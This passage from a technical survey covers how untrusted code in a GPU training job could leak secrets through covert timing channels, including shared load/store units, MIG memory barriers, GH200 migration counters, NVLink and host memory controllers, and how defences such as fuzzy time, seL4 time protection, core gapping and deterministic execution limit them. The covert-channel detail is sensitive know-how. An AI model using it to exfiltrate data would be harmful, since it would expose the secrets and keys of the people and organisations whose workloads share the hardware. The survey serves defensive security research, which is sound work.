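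The leak came from the network's activation functions, which transform the output of each neuron. Many of these call the exponential function, and standard implementations of that function run different code depending on the size of the input. The page records showed which code the enclave had run. The attackers could calculate the secret weights by varying the network's inputs and finding the points where the enclave switched from one piece of code to another.

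The attack recovered every weight in the first layer, with an average error below 1% after about 20 queries per weight. It recovered the deeper layers only partly and under specific conditions. The attackers knew the program's source code and could choose its inputs. At 20 queries per weight, a model with 70 billion weights would take more than a trillion queries, so this attack is not a realistic way to steal the company's model. The attack was tested on a finished model answering queries, not during training.

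The study is still a bad sign for anyone who relies on an enclave to confine untrusted code. The victim program leaked its weights by accident, whereas a malicious one could choose its memory accesses to make the signal as clear as possible. Intel advises developers to avoid memory accesses that depend on secrets, which can protect an honest program, but the author of a malicious package will ignore that advice.

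Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an efficient and provable defence against cache channels needs changes to the hardware. Until those changes are made, they suggest measures such as giving sandboxes separate processor cores, limiting how often sandboxes can exit and adding noise.

### Accelerators that do not trust the host

Another approach puts the enclave on the chip that does the training and treats the whole host as hostile. *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2023) describes extensions called ITX, built into a chip from the British company Graphcore. Data and code stay encrypted until they are inside the chip, which has encryption engines fast enough to keep up with the PCIe bus. On a development board, ITX slowed standard training workloads by less than 5%.

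ITX gives one workload the entire device until it finishes, so no other tenant can observe it from the same chip. Graphcore's design also removes some common sources of timing differences. The cores have no caches and use on-chip memory with a fixed access time. The compiler schedules in advance when each core computes and when data moves, including transfers to the host. This resembles Lampson's masking, because the secret data has much less influence over what outsiders can observe. They can still learn some things, such as how many steps a program took if it trains until its error falls below a threshold.

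Vaswani and colleagues aimed to protect against side channels based on memory access patterns, but generally excluded timing, power measurements and physical probes. The links between chips in their prototype were unencrypted, so someone with physical access could read the data passing over them. The team planned to encrypt these links in later generations.

In *GUARDAIN*, Dhar, Thorens and colleagues obtained similar protection on an existing chip, Huawei's Ascend 910A, by changing its firmware and supporting software. GuardAIn cuts off the host's access to the relevant memory before the chip decrypts anything, and restores it only after encrypting the results. It also checks the full list of jobs before execution begins, to prevent a hostile host from adding a job, such as one that copies the data out.

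In tests, inference slowed by 0.028% for a language model with eight billion parameters and by 0.91% for one with 125 million. Training a language model with 162 million parameters took 0.16% longer. These conditions were favourable because a job that computes for a long time on data already in the chip spends little of that time on encryption. Training across many chips would have to move much more data.

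GuardAIn also serves only one tenant at a time. Dhar and colleagues argue that this is a minor limitation because large language models fill most of an accelerator's memory anyway. They exclude side channels from their threat model, so the low overheads do not account for defences against timing attacks.

### Confidential GPUs in late 2026

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing with its H100 GPU, which can attest to its firmware and encrypt its traffic with the host. Unlike ITX and GuardAIn, the H100 needs a confidential virtual machine on the host's processor. The virtual machine's operating system and GPU driver therefore become part of the trusted computing base. In our company's case, the untrusted code runs in the same virtual machine and could attack both.

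The H100 cannot read a confidential virtual machine's private memory directly. The guest has to copy encrypted data to a shared buffer, and the GPU then fetches and decrypts it. Newer hardware can avoid this copy by using Intel's TDX Connect or AMD's SEV-TIO. The guest checks a device's attestation, the hardware encrypts the PCIe link, and the device can then access private memory directly. The processor, firmware, hypervisor, guest kernel and GPU must all support this, so a customer has to check what a particular cloud offers.

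Support for multiple GPUs has also improved. The H100 leaves NVLink traffic between GPUs unencrypted, but the next generation, Blackwell, can encrypt it. In January 2026 NVIDIA announced that its Vera Rubin systems would extend the protection to a whole rack of 72 GPUs. NVLink encryption does not cover the ordinary network over which our company's two servers exchange gradients. The guest has to encrypt the gradients before they reach the network card, unless the card is also inside the protected boundary.

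Intel and AMD still do not promise protection against an attacker who tampers with the hardware. In October 2025, an attack called TEE.fail used a device on the memory bus to extract attestation keys from an Intel server. Someone with such keys can make an unprotected machine pass for an enclave. The attack requires physical access to the server, which an insider at a cloud provider might have.

Intel also puts certain timing channels outside SGX's scope, as Hunt and colleagues noted when they built Chiron. This exclusion matters more for untrusted training code, because exploiting these channels requires no physical access. Encrypted PCIe and NVLink connections hide the contents of the gradients, but the code in the enclave can still delay the encrypted packets by making heavy use of the host's memory.

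## Covert channels between workloads on one GPU server

If the provider rents out the rest of the company's server, the listener can be another tenant running a program there that times its own work. The malicious package can signal to that program by slowing it down, so the listener does not have to watch the network.

Two tenants on a server may run on the same GPU cores, on different partitions of one GPU, or on different GPUs, with or without a direct link between them. Researchers have found covert channels in each of these arrangements. They measured the bit rates with a cooperating sender and receiver. Spying on an honest workload is harder and usually reveals much less.

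### Programs on the same GPU cores

NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets several programs run on one GPU at the same time. Miao, Zhang and colleagues explain in *Veiled Pathways* that MPS limits how much computing capacity and memory each program can use, but the programs still share caches, memory bandwidth and scheduling hardware.

The fastest channel mentioned so far works under MPS. *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks* traces it to the load/store unit, which handles almost every memory instruction on a GPU core. Before this unit reads from the core's cache, it checks whether the data is there, and it can do this for only one instruction at a time. A program that issues many such instructions therefore delays any other program on the same core, and the other program can measure the delay. The channel is faster on newer hardware, with 20 Mbit/s on NVIDIA's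 V100 and 44 Mbit/s on the H100. One program can also use the unit to stall another almost completely, which slowed a matrix multiplication on an H100 by a factor of up to 563.

Giving each program its own part of the GPU's memory would not remove every channel, because the whole memory runs at one clock speed. Miao and colleagues used this speed as a covert channel on the RTX 3080, a desktop GPU. Its memory runs at 405 MHz when the GPU is idle and at 9,251 MHz when a program is running under MPS. Any user can read the current speed through NVIDIA's monitoring library. The channel is slow because the clock takes a while to drop after a program ends.

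### One GPU split into partitions

Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), NVIDIA's stronger way of sharing a GPU, divides one data-centre GPU into as many as seven instances. Each has its own cores, memory and part of the L2 cache, the large cache that all cores would otherwise share. Programs in different instances do not share a load/store unit, so MIG closes the 44 Mbit/s channel. Most cache attacks work by pushing another program's data out of the cache, and *Behind Bars* (Gu, Levine and colleagues, 2026) also confirmed that a program in one instance cannot do this to another instance's data in the L2 cache.

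The instances still share other parts. Miao and colleagues found that instances share the GPU's PCIe connection to the host, and that how much of it each one gets depends on what the others are doing. They used this to build a covert channel, which they reported to NVIDIA in February 2024. Earlier research had shown that instances on A100-generation GPUs share a cache of address translations. According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA says it has fixed that problem in the H100 generation.

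Gu and colleagues then found a channel through the L2 cache itself, although MIG had divided it correctly. The channel depends on memory barriers, instructions that make a program finish its earlier memory operations before it starts new ones. A barrier in one instance also affects the cache partitions of the other instances. The GPU issues barriers whenever a program launches work on it, and frequent launches in one instance slowed a certain kind of memory read in another by about 0.7%. The delay was tiny but steady enough for a receiver to detect.

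On an H100 running only the sender and receiver, the channel's capacity peaked at 1.57 kbit/s after allowing for errors. At that rate, a 256-bit key takes about 0.2 seconds to leak and the company's gigabyte of records takes two months. When Gu and colleagues added one other workload that launched work 1,000 times a second, the capacity fell to 1.30 kbit/s. With two workloads at 3,000 launches a second, it fell to 0.77 kbit/s, so noise from other tenants halved the capacity but did not come close to closing the channel.

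The results were the same on an H200 and with drivers released over the course of a year. On the older A100 and A30, launching work does not issue barriers, but a cooperating sender can issue them in other ways, so the covert channel still works. Gu and colleagues could not test MIG together with NVIDIA's confidential computing, because NVIDIA had not released the necessary driver.

They suggest two countermeasures but tested neither. A tenant could issue extra barriers at random to hide the real ones, or combine its work into fewer, longer launches. The second would not help against untrusted code, because the malicious package controls how often it launches work.

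#### Shared memory counters on the GH200

*PAGE404* describes two further channels between MIG instances, on NVIDIA's GH200. This module combines a 72-core Arm processor with an H100-generation GPU, and the GPU can work directly on data in the processor's memory. Hardware counters record how often the GPU uses each region of that memory. After 256 accesses, the driver moves the data the GPU is using into the GPU's own memory, where access is faster.

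The GPU has only 256 of these counters, and MIG does not divide them between instances. When one tenant uses many regions of memory, the hardware takes counters away from the other tenant's regions, and the counts for those regions restart from zero. The other tenant can detect this because its data does not move when it should. Neither tenant needs special privileges for this.

The basic channel carried 8,500 bit/s with 1.5% of bits wrong. The formula from the first section gives a capacity of about 7,500 bit/s, enough to leak a two-kilobyte claim file in two seconds and the full gigabyte in 12 days. A version that used more of the counters reached 15,500 bit/s with about 5% of bits wrong, which gives a capacity of roughly 11,000 bit/s. These capacities are estimates, like the earlier figure from this study.

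The second channel, mentioned earlier, carries 8,100 bit/s with 4% errors. It runs through the driver, which moves data for both tenants and handles the stages of each move one after another. A tenant that keeps the driver busy delays the other's moves. The sender cannot control precisely how busy the driver is, so the message got through in only about half of all runs.

The two tenants share a driver because they run in containers. NVIDIA's vGPU software would give each tenant its own driver, but it does not support Arm processors, so containers are the strongest separation available between MIG instances on a GH200.

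NVIDIA told the researchers that it did not consider their findings a security issue. It said that the side-channel leakage was coarse-grained and that untrusted tenants do not share NVLink. The researchers reply that their attack does not require tenants to share a physical NVLink connection, and that on machines with several GH200s, tenants could still delay one another through the driver.

NVIDIA's point about coarse leakage applies to spying on honest programs, but not to the covert channel, which can leak a key in about 0.03 seconds. The point about NVLink would be a good answer if providers never put unrelated tenants on the same GH200, but then they would not need MIG to protect tenants from each other.

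*PAGE404* proposes giving each instance its own counters, which only NVIDIA could do, and separating the tenants' use of the driver. The researchers tested neither defence. Even vGPU, which gives tenants separate drivers, might only move the delays into the manager program that serves all those drivers. *PAGE404* cites *MIGraine*, which found leakage between MIG instances running as separate vGPUs.

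### Separate GPUs joined by NVLink

Tenants who each have a whole GPU no longer share cores, caches or counters, but they may still share the NVLink connections between GPUs. *NVBleed* (Zhang, Marquez and colleagues, 2025) studied these connections on two older systems, an NVIDIA server with eight P100 GPUs and a Google Cloud machine with eight V100s.

The sender and receiver ran on different GPUs and copied data over the same link. When both copy at once, each has to wait for the other. Even a four-byte transfer by one program delayed the other's by more than 10%. The channel reached 70.6 kbit/s with 4.8% errors on the V100s and 60.7 kbit/s with 1.9% errors on the P100s. The formula gives capacities of about 51 kbit/s for the V100s and 53 kbit/s for the P100s, so the P100 channel carries slightly more information despite its lower bit rate. Either could leak the gigabyte in under two days.

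A second channel used performance counters, which NVIDIA provides to show developers how much data their programs send over NVLink. Some of these counters add up the traffic of every program on the link, so a receiver can read the sender's activity from them directly. This channel was much slower, at 1.9 kbit/s on the V100s and 1.4 kbit/s on the P100s, with error rates of 7.5% and 8.8%. NVIDIA's profiling tool takes a long time to read the counters, and the readings are noisy.

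In both covert channels, the two programs ran in the same virtual machine or on the same unpartitioned server. Colleagues might share a machine this way, but cloud customers would normally have separate virtual machines. Zhang and colleagues therefore also rented a machine with four V100s, created two virtual machines inside it and gave each two GPUs. The attacker could no longer slow the victim's transfers. But an unused NVLink connection still joined one of the attacker's GPUs to one of the victim's, and the counters on the attacker's GPU changed in step with the victim's traffic.

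The attacker could usually tell from those counters which of 50 cartoon characters the victim was rendering, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that goes up to 100%) of 89%. This is a side-channel result. A cooperating sender could presumably use the same counters, but Zhang and colleagues did not measure a covert channel.

It is also unclear whether real customers are exposed to this. The researchers set up both virtual machines themselves, so the test does not show that Google would join two customers' GPUs this way. NVIDIA's driver has been able to restrict access to the counters since 2019, but tenants who control their own virtual machines can install an older driver. The researchers also did not test newer servers, which connect GPUs through NVLink switches.

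Restricting the counters helps only partly. When Zhang and colleagues limited readings to one a second, the attacker still identified the characters with a score above 40%, compared with 2% for guessing. If the attacker and victim shared a virtual machine, the attacker could estimate the traffic from delays instead of the counters, with a score above 83%.

### Separate GPUs with no link

*A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* explains how two GPUs with no NVLink between them can still signal through host memory. The receiver's GPU repeatedly reads from its own buffer in host memory and times the reads. The reads take longer when the sender's GPU is writing to host memory, because both GPUs depend on the same memory controller, the circuit that carries out reads and writes.

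The delay depends more on how many different pages of memory the sender writes to than on how much data it writes. At a constant 4 GB/s, writing over a large area delayed the receiver's reads by about 80 nanoseconds, while rewriting a small area caused no such delay. The researchers attribute the delay to the IOMMU's small cache of recent address translations. If the sender uses more pages than the cache can hold, the IOMMU has to look up the missing translations in tables in host memory, and these lookups compete with the receiver's reads.

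To test this explanation, the team switched the IOMMU on, off and on again. With it on, the sender's writes delayed the receiver's reads by 70 to 79 nanoseconds. With it off, the delay disappeared, and the receiver could do little better than guess whether the sender was active. The delay returned to 70 nanoseconds once the IOMMU was back on. A coincidence or gradual drift is therefore very unlikely, but switching off the IOMMU may also change other things about how data reaches memory, so the test doesn't prove that the table lookups cause the delay. The team ran the test on only one of its three machines because it did not administer the others.

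Providers can't use this as a fix, because they need the IOMMU to keep tenants out of each other's memory.

A second test used a server with two processor sockets, each with its own memory. When both GPUs used memory on the same socket, the sender's writes added 336 nanoseconds to the receiver's reads, which normally took 845 nanoseconds. When the sender used memory on the other socket, its writes added only 0.3 nanoseconds. The results were similar when the receiver moved to the other socket, so the small effect was not due to a lack of traffic from the sender. This is strong evidence that the two GPUs interfere with each other at the memory controller.

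On the same server, the sender transmitted 512 random bits at 20 bit/s without error. In three later runs at that speed, 1–2% of the bits were wrong. Errors are more frequent at higher speeds because the sender's traffic also slows the receiver's measurements. The receiver gets about 17 readings per bit at 20 bit/s but only three at 100 bit/s.

The team ran this covert channel between two ordinary processes. In separate tests, the receiver could also detect the other GPU's activity from inside a container and from another user's account. The tests did not include virtual machines, but those on the same socket would still share a memory controller.

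#### Two defences that worked

One defence is to put tenants who do not trust each other on separate memory controllers, which almost eliminated the signal in the cross-socket test. This works against untrusted code, because the provider decides where each tenant's memory goes. But a two-socket server can separate only two tenants this way, however many GPUs it has, and the researchers did not measure the drawbacks of the restriction.

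The other defence is for a program to write to the same large area of memory whatever it is doing. In tests, an attacker who adapted to the defence tried to tell two workloads apart. Without the defence, the attacker was right 96% of the time. This fell to 70% when the program padded its writes to cover 64 MiB, and to 47%, which is no better than guessing, at 256 MiB. The padding uses memory space and bandwidth, and the tests did not measure its effect on the speed of a real workload.

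A malicious package would not pad its own writes, so a trusted component would have to generate the extra traffic. That component would also have to hide changes in the amount of data, which still affect the signal once the area is large.

### What honest workloads reveal

Most of these studies also tested side-channel attacks, which revealed what kind of work the victim was doing but not the contents of its data.

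Each language model uses the GPU in a characteristic pattern, which makes it easy to recognise. From another MIG instance, Gu and colleagues scored 94% at identifying which of 20 models a victim was running. For one small model, they also counted the tokens (pieces of words) in its answers, with 97% accuracy for answers of 30 to 100 tokens. The model handled one request at a time, and the attacker could not have matched the lengths to individual requests if it had handled several together.

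*PAGE404* reports similar accuracy for 20 models on the GH200. But when the researchers trained their classifier on one cloud and tested it on another, accuracy fell to 72%. That is still far better than guessing and probably closer to what a real attacker could expect.

The attack through host memory recovered the length of a model's answers almost perfectly when the attacker could tell where each request began and ended. For the three larger models, this succeeded in only six of nine trials with a freshly started victim. The attacker could sometimes tell whether the model had refused a request, because some models give short refusals, but not with Mistral-7B, which generally answered the same prompts at full length.

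These victims kept part of the model in host memory, which caused steady traffic. The researchers then tested a more typical production setup, which used the serving program vLLM and the add-on LMCache to store intermediate results in host memory. The attacker did no better than chance in any of the four configurations, including one that handled 48 requests at once.

The likely reason is that this setup writes in bursts of about 16 milliseconds and is quiet in between. In a separate test with artificial traffic, the researchers found no leakage when writes averaged less than about 2 GB/s, and the signal grew stronger as the traffic became steadier. They regard this threshold as approximate because it comes from a single run.

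A company that only serves a model in this way therefore faces little risk from an eavesdropper on the next GPU. Our company has no such protection, because a malicious package can write to host memory as heavily and steadily as the signal requires. Training jobs can also partly hide this traffic, since saving a large model's progress can itself produce heavy writes.

### Comparing the channels

The table lists the covert channels whose rates have been measured. The figure for memory barriers is a capacity, which accounts for errors, and the others are raw bit rates.

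| Shared part | Study | GPUs | Rate and errors | Separation between the programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load/store unit | *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks* | V100 to H100 | 20–44 Mbit/s, under 1% | Separate processes on the same GPU cores |
| Migration counters | *PAGE404* | GH200 | 8.5 kbit/s, 1.5%; 15.5 kbit/s, about 5% | MIG instances |
| GPU driver | *PAGE404* | GH200 | 8.1 kbit/s, 4%; half of runs fail | MIG instances |
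| Memory barriers | Gu and colleagues | H100 | 1.57 kbit/s capacity | MIG instances |
| NVLink bandwidth | Zhang and colleagues | V100; P100 | 70.6 kbit/s, 4.8%; 60.7 kbit/s, 1.9% | Separate GPUs, same operating system |
| NVLink counters | Zhang and colleagues | V100; P100 | 1.9 kbit/s, 7.5%; 1.4 kbit/s, 8.8% | Separate GPUs, same operating system |
| Host memory controller | *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* | RTX PRO 5000 and 6000 | 20 bit/s, 0–2% | Separate GPUs with no NVLink |

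Each step in separating the workloads removed some channels and left others. MIG removed the shared load/store unit but left the counters, the driver and the effects of barriers. Putting the workloads on separate GPUs removed the counters but left NVLink, and GPUs without NVLink still shared host memory.

The rates do not fall steadily as separation increases, since the NVLink channel between two GPUs was several times faster than any of the MIG channels within one GPU. This does not show that MIG is safer, because the NVLink tests used much older GPUs and the programs shared an operating system. The rates also depend on how much effort each team put into its channel. A defender should treat them as minimums, because a better design might well be faster on the same hardware.

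An attacker in a real data centre would often face worse conditions. The researchers controlled both programs and generally kept other work off the machine. A real attacker would first have to get a receiver onto the same server as the company's job, and the provider decides where jobs run. Other tenants would add noise, although the barrier channel kept about half its capacity in the noisiest test. But an attacker who wants only a key would need to share a memory controller with the company's job for just a few seconds.

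Renting bare metal would keep other tenants off the server, but the company would pay for any GPUs it did not use. It would still have to worry about an insider who controls the provider's software on the host or watches the network.

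## Closing covert channels while the processor stays shared

A provider that keeps several customers on one server needs to close the channels between them. According to *Deterministically Deterring Timing Attacks in Deterland* (Wu and Ford, 2015), a timing channel needs a resource that both sides can reach and a clock for measuring delays. The provider can make the clocks less precise, make programs take turns using the resource, or give each program its own part of it. The remaining option is deterministic execution, in which a program's secrets cannot affect when its outputs appear.

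### Fuzzy clocks in the VAX security kernel

Digital Equipment Corporation designed its VAX security kernel, a hypervisor, to earn A1, the strictest rating in the US government's criteria for trusted computers. The processors in a VAX shared one memory bus. A program on one processor could signal to a program on another by flooding the bus or leaving it idle, which the second program could detect by timing its own requests. Gray's *On Introducing Noise into the Bus-Contention Channel* put the rate of this channel at 1,000 bit/s or more.

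Digital responded with fuzzy time, which Wei-Ming Hu (1992) describes as a collection of techniques that make every clock available to a program noisy. The kernel holds all events that could serve as a clock, such as timer interrupts and the arrival of data from a disk, until the next tick of a fuzzy clock, which ticks at random intervals averaging 20 milliseconds. Outgoing requests also wait for a tick. Programs can still read the time of day, but it changes only at ticks and is rounded to the nearest tenth of a second.

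The receiver on the memory bus now gets about 50 readings a second instead of 1,000. Each processor has its own fuzzy clock, so the sender cannot line up its signals with the receiver's readings. The sender could try to send more bits per reading by using several levels of load, but each extra bit doubles the number of levels required.

Hu reported that less than 10 bit/s remained. At 10 bit/s, our company's gigabyte of records would take 25 years to leak, but a 256-bit key would take only 26 seconds. Gray points out that the reported rate is only a minimum, because Digital's team measured it with a sender and receiver they had built. Calculating the channel's capacity would give the maximum rate, but Hu's team believed that the problem was intractable, and Gray's own attempts failed. A sender that can change the load every millisecond has 2¹⁰⁰ possible signals in a tenth of a second, and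 the calculation has to find the best mixture of them. Gray later added, in *On analyzing the bus-contention channel under fuzzy time* (1993), that the capacity depends on assumptions about the environment.

Trostle (1993) modelled a fuzzy-time system with the same 20-millisecond average and predicted a covert channel of roughly 50 bit/s, which would leak the key in five seconds. Trostle's proposed countermeasures included redesigning the scheduler.

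Fuzzy time used 5–6% of the processor's capacity in benchmarks that ran several programs at once. Gray lists drawbacks that this figure leaves out. Each disk request waits for one tick on the way out and another on the way back, which probably slows databases. Some real-time programs cannot work without an accurate clock. The kernel also needed so much random data that its designers accepted a lower-quality random number generator. An attacker who could predict the generator's output could undo much of the protection. Digital eventually cancelled the project.

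*Eliminating Fine Grained Timers in Xen* (Vattikonda, Das and Shacham, 2011) took up the idea for a modern hypervisor. Hiding the official timers is not enough, because a thread that keeps adding one to a counter in shared memory is a usable clock, as Wu and Ford note. An insider at a network switch also has a clock that no software on the host can blur, so the host would have to randomise when packets leave.

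### Why noise slows a channel without closing it

A sender can overcome noise by repeating itself. Suppose each reading is right 75% of the time, and errors strike independently. The sender transmits the same bit several times, and the receiver goes with the majority:

| Repetitions | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 75% |
| 3 | 84% |
| 9 | 95% |
| 19 | 99% |

Proctor and Neumann (1992), in *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, apply this error rate to a channel that carries one bit every 17 minutes. A spy who wants the answer to a yes-or-no question with 99% confidence needs 19 repetitions, which take about five hours, so the noise delays the leak but doesn't prevent it. Repetition is also an inefficient code, since it uses only about 5% of the channel's raw rate, while the capacity formula from the first section gives a limit of 19% for a channel with 25% errors.

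The same thing happens when the receiver measures delays. Suppose the sender's activity changes the average delay by d, and random noise has a standard deviation of σ. The average of n independent readings has noise of only

σ / √n

To keep the same reliability, n has to grow in proportion to (σ/d)². Doubling the noise therefore cuts the sender's rate to about a quarter. To reduce a noisy 10 kbit/s channel to 1 bit/s, the defender would need roughly 100 times as much noise, which would affect honest programs too.

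In a large training job, an attacker can recover some of the lost leakage rate. *Plugging Side-Channel Leaks with Timing Information Flow Control*, a 2012 paper, points out that an attacker who shares hardware with a victim on several cores and machines can multiply the leakage rate. For example, a malicious package running on 100 servers could send a different part of a secret from each.

Gray's alternative to fuzzy time was to build a secure mode and an ordinary mode into the hardware that connects each processor to the bus, and switch between them at random. Both the channel's capacity and the loss of performance can be calculated from the share of time spent in secure mode. If the hardware is always in secure mode, the channel closes completely without the need for noise, because one processor's requests can no longer affect another's.

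### Taking turns in seL4

In *Time Protection*, Ge, Chothia and colleagues (2018) made programs take turns on a processor and reset it between turns. They modified seL4, a very small operating system kernel. seL4 had computer-checked mathematical proofs that it enforces confidentiality and has no covert storage channels, but the proofs did not cover timing.

The kernel places programs in security domains and blocks communication between them. When the processor switches from one domain to another, the kernel empties the small caches and similar memory structures inside the processor core. Emptying the large caches would take too long, so the kernel divides them between domains by page colouring. A memory page's physical address determines which part of a large cache can hold it. Pages that compete for the same part have the same colour, and the kernel gives each domain different colours.

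For a cache of size S and pages of size P, the number of colours is

S / (wP)

where w is the number of places in the cache that can hold any given piece of data. The 256-kilobyte L2 cache on the Intel test machine had w = 8, so with 4-kilobyte pages it had eight colours. The same formula gives only one colour for the 32-kilobyte L1 data cache, so the kernel cannot divide that cache and has to flush it.

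Dividing the programs' memory still leaves the kernel's own code in shared parts of the cache. In one test, a sender signalled at 395 bit/s simply by choosing which system calls to make. Ge and colleagues closed this channel by giving each domain its own copy of the kernel. A switch between domains then works like this:

1. A timer interrupt ends the first domain's turn.
2. The kernel blocks that domain's other interrupts, so they cannot go off during somebody else's turn.
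3. It switches to the next domain's program and copy of the kernel, and allows that domain's interrupts.
4. It flushes the caches and other stored state inside the core.
5. It reads all the data that the kernel copies still share, so that this data is in the cache whatever the previous domain did.
6. It waits until a fixed time has passed since the timer interrupt.
7. It sets the timer for the next turn and starts the program.

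Flushing takes longer when the cache holds more modified data, so without the wait, a sender could signal through the length of the flush. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) leaves the choice of waiting time to the system's designer, who sets it separately for each domain. The time must be long enough to cover the slowest possible flush.

The researchers measured each channel by the average number of bits that a receiver could learn from one signal:

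| Channel | Intel, unprotected | Intel, protected | Arm, unprotected | Arm, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 data cache | 4.0 | 0.0006 | 2.0 | 0.030 |
| Branch history | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.0002 |
| L2 cache | 2.7 | 0.051 | 1.9 | 0.0014 |
| Length of the flush | 0.0084 | 0.0005 | 1.4 | 0.016 |

All the protected figures except the one for Intel's L2 cache are low enough to be measurement noise. Ge and colleagues blame the L2 leak on the prefetcher, a circuit that predicts which data a program will need next. Turning the prefetcher off cut the leak from 0.051 bits to 0.0064. If two domains take turns of 10 milliseconds each, a leak of 0.051 bits amounts to about 2.5 bit/s, and a key could leak in under two minutes.

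The protection had little effect on speed. A switch took 30 microseconds on the Intel machine, compared with 271 for flushing every cache, and the waiting time slowed programs by about 0.7%. Page colouring slowed most test programs by less than 2%, although one slowed by 6.5% on the Arm machine when it had only half the cache. Some programs ran faster because other programs could no longer push their data out of the cache.

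Intel's processor had no usable instruction for flushing only the L1 caches, so the kernel had to push out the old contents by reading through a block of memory and following a long chain of jumps. This method relies on guesses about undocumented hardware and may not clear everything. Ge and colleagues think manufacturers could easily add the missing instructions.

The memory bus is a harder problem, which Ge and colleagues left out of scope as probably impossible to solve on the hardware of the time. Intel's processors could limit how much memory bandwidth each core used, but only approximately. To confine untrusted code, they therefore allow only one domain to run at a time, even on a machine with many cores. For public clouds, where different customers' workloads run simultaneously, they aim to stop side channels but not covert channels. If our company shared a server under the one-domain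 rule, the GPUs running our work would have to stop whenever another customer's turn came.

### Separate cores for confidential virtual machines

Giving each customer their own processor cores avoids this waiting. Castes and Baumann (2024) did this for confidential virtual machines in *Sharing is leaking*, and called the design core gapping. Their main concern was transient-execution flaws such as Spectre, in which a processor starts work speculatively, then discards it but leaves traces of secret data behind.

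A confidential virtual machine cannot rely on the hypervisor to keep other software off its cores, because the hypervisor may be hostile. Castes and Baumann gave this job to the trusted firmware on Arm processors. This firmware already protects confidential virtual machines, and customers can check it through attestation. It runs each virtual processor on only one, fixed physical core. When the virtual machine needs something from the hypervisor, the firmware writes the request to shared memory, and the hypervisor handles it on a different core. The hypervisor gets the core back only after the virtual machine has shut down.

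Of the more than 30 processor flaws that had broken isolation since 2018, researchers had shown only two leaking data between cores in typical cloud settings. One of these, NetSpectre, leaked fewer than 10 bits an hour in a cloud. Core gapping would therefore have blocked almost all the known attacks, including those using flaws that were undiscovered when the customer started the machine.

In tests with the same total number of cores, the core-gapped machine performed about as well as an ordinary virtual machine on processor-heavy work, even though it gave up one core to the hypervisor. The database Redis handled roughly 10% more requests in two of three tests and 25% more in the third. Network latency was up to twice as high when the hypervisor emulated the network card, but the difference was small when the virtual machine had direct access to a real one. Arm servers with the necessary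 security features were not yet on sale, so the team measured speed on a server without them.

The cores still share the last-level cache, the links between cores, the memory controller and the power supply. Castes and Baumann recommend dividing the cache in hardware but exclude attacks through the cache or power use from their threat model. Core gapping also does not prevent two GPUs from competing for the same memory controller, as described in the previous section. The design assumes that customers trust the software in their own virtual machines, so, like Hecate, it does not stop a malicious package from signalling through its requests to the hypervisor.

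*Core slicing* goes further and removes the shared hypervisor. Each customer gets a fixed set of cores and a fixed area of memory. Castes and Baumann say this requires hardware changes.

### Deterministic execution

Wu and Ford's hypervisor, Deterland, lets customers share hardware but hides how long anything takes. A program running on it can read only an artificial clock, which advances with the number of instructions the program has executed. If another customer's program slows the processor down, the artificial clock slows equally, so the first program cannot measure the delay.

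Deterland also has to deal with outside observers, who have real clocks. It collects a virtual machine's outputs and releases them together at the end of a fixed interval, so a program can no longer signal by sending one packet a few microseconds late. Customers choose among intervals that trade speed against leakage. Deterland limits the leakage rate but does not promise to reduce it to zero. In some configurations, the overhead was below 10% for programs that mostly compute or can tolerate delays, but it was higher for interactive programs.

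GPU training fits this design poorly. Deterland's protected boundary contains no real hardware except the processor and memory, and virtual machines cannot access any device directly, because a device could serve as a clock. This rules out passing a GPU through to the guest. Extending the artificial clock to a GPU would be difficult, since a GPU runs thousands of threads at once and has no single instruction count to represent time. Even on ordinary x86 processors, Deterland has to count instructions with slow software techniques.

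Deterland also delays traffic between servers that belong to the same customer. NCCL sends a gradient in chunks through a limited buffer. If that buffer held 4 megabytes and emptied once every 10 milliseconds, the company's 140-gigabyte gradient would take almost six minutes to send at every training step. A larger buffer or shorter intervals would help. Wu and Ford suggest that a deterministic protocol between servers could one day avoid the delays, but they did not build one.

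### Can fine-grained sharing be made safe?

Researchers disagree about whether these remedies could ever remove all covert channels from a shared processor. Proctor and Neumann argued in 1992 that they could not. A system leaks when it divides resources according to demand, because one user can then observe how much another wants. Fixed shares avoid this and can work well for a disk or network card, but Proctor and Neumann thought dividing a general-purpose processor this way would be impractical. They recommended using each processor for only one level of secrecy and building trusted disk drives and network units to connect the processors. Lee and colleagues take a similar view of today's hardware, describing covert-channel defences at this fine level as widely believed to be impossible.

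Later attacks have given this view more support. *Rain*, by Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues, used old transient-execution flaws to leak data from real public clouds, which many people had assumed were too noisy for such attacks. New hardware can also open new covert channels. *When Mitigations Backfire* (2025) examines PRAC, a feature that protects memory chips against Rowhammer, an attack that corrupts data by repeatedly accessing nearby memory. When PRAC intervenes, it can block a whole memory channel for 350 nanoseconds. A program can detect this pause even if it uses different memory banks from the program that triggered it.

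The same study also presents a redesigned version of PRAC that removes all the timing channels the feature creates. The redesign doesn't require dividing the memory, but it reduces bandwidth somewhat. Ge and colleagues showed on the Arm machine that a kernel can close every channel they tested within a core, with little overhead, when the hardware provides the right instructions. Castes and Baumann add that dividing caches and memory controllers is practical because these components are further from the core, where a small delay matters less.

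*Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) has since described time protection and the hardware features it needs in a mathematical form that can connect to seL4's existing proofs. According to the paper, an earlier prototype could not remove the channels completely because the processors of the time lacked some of those features.

A proof of this kind can cover only the hardware state that its model includes. The MIG barrier channel came from an interaction that dividing the cache did not address, and a proof whose model left out that interaction would not have covered the channel. The optimists therefore need manufacturers to document everything that can affect timing and provide a way to reset or divide it, for each new generation of hardware. That seems achievable for a small processor that runs one domain at a time. It is much less likely for a rented server whose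 processors and GPUs come from different companies and run several customers' jobs at once. None of the four systems was tested on such a server.

Our company also has less to gain from fine-grained sharing than most cloud customers, because a large training job can fill whole servers. The company can therefore keep other tenants off those servers without wasting much hardware. But if the company's sandbox monitor runs on the same host, the malicious package can still delay the monitor's packets. Proctor and Neumann's trusted network unit would avoid this because it is separate from the processor that runs the untrusted code.

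## Enforcement on a separate network computer: the IOValve design

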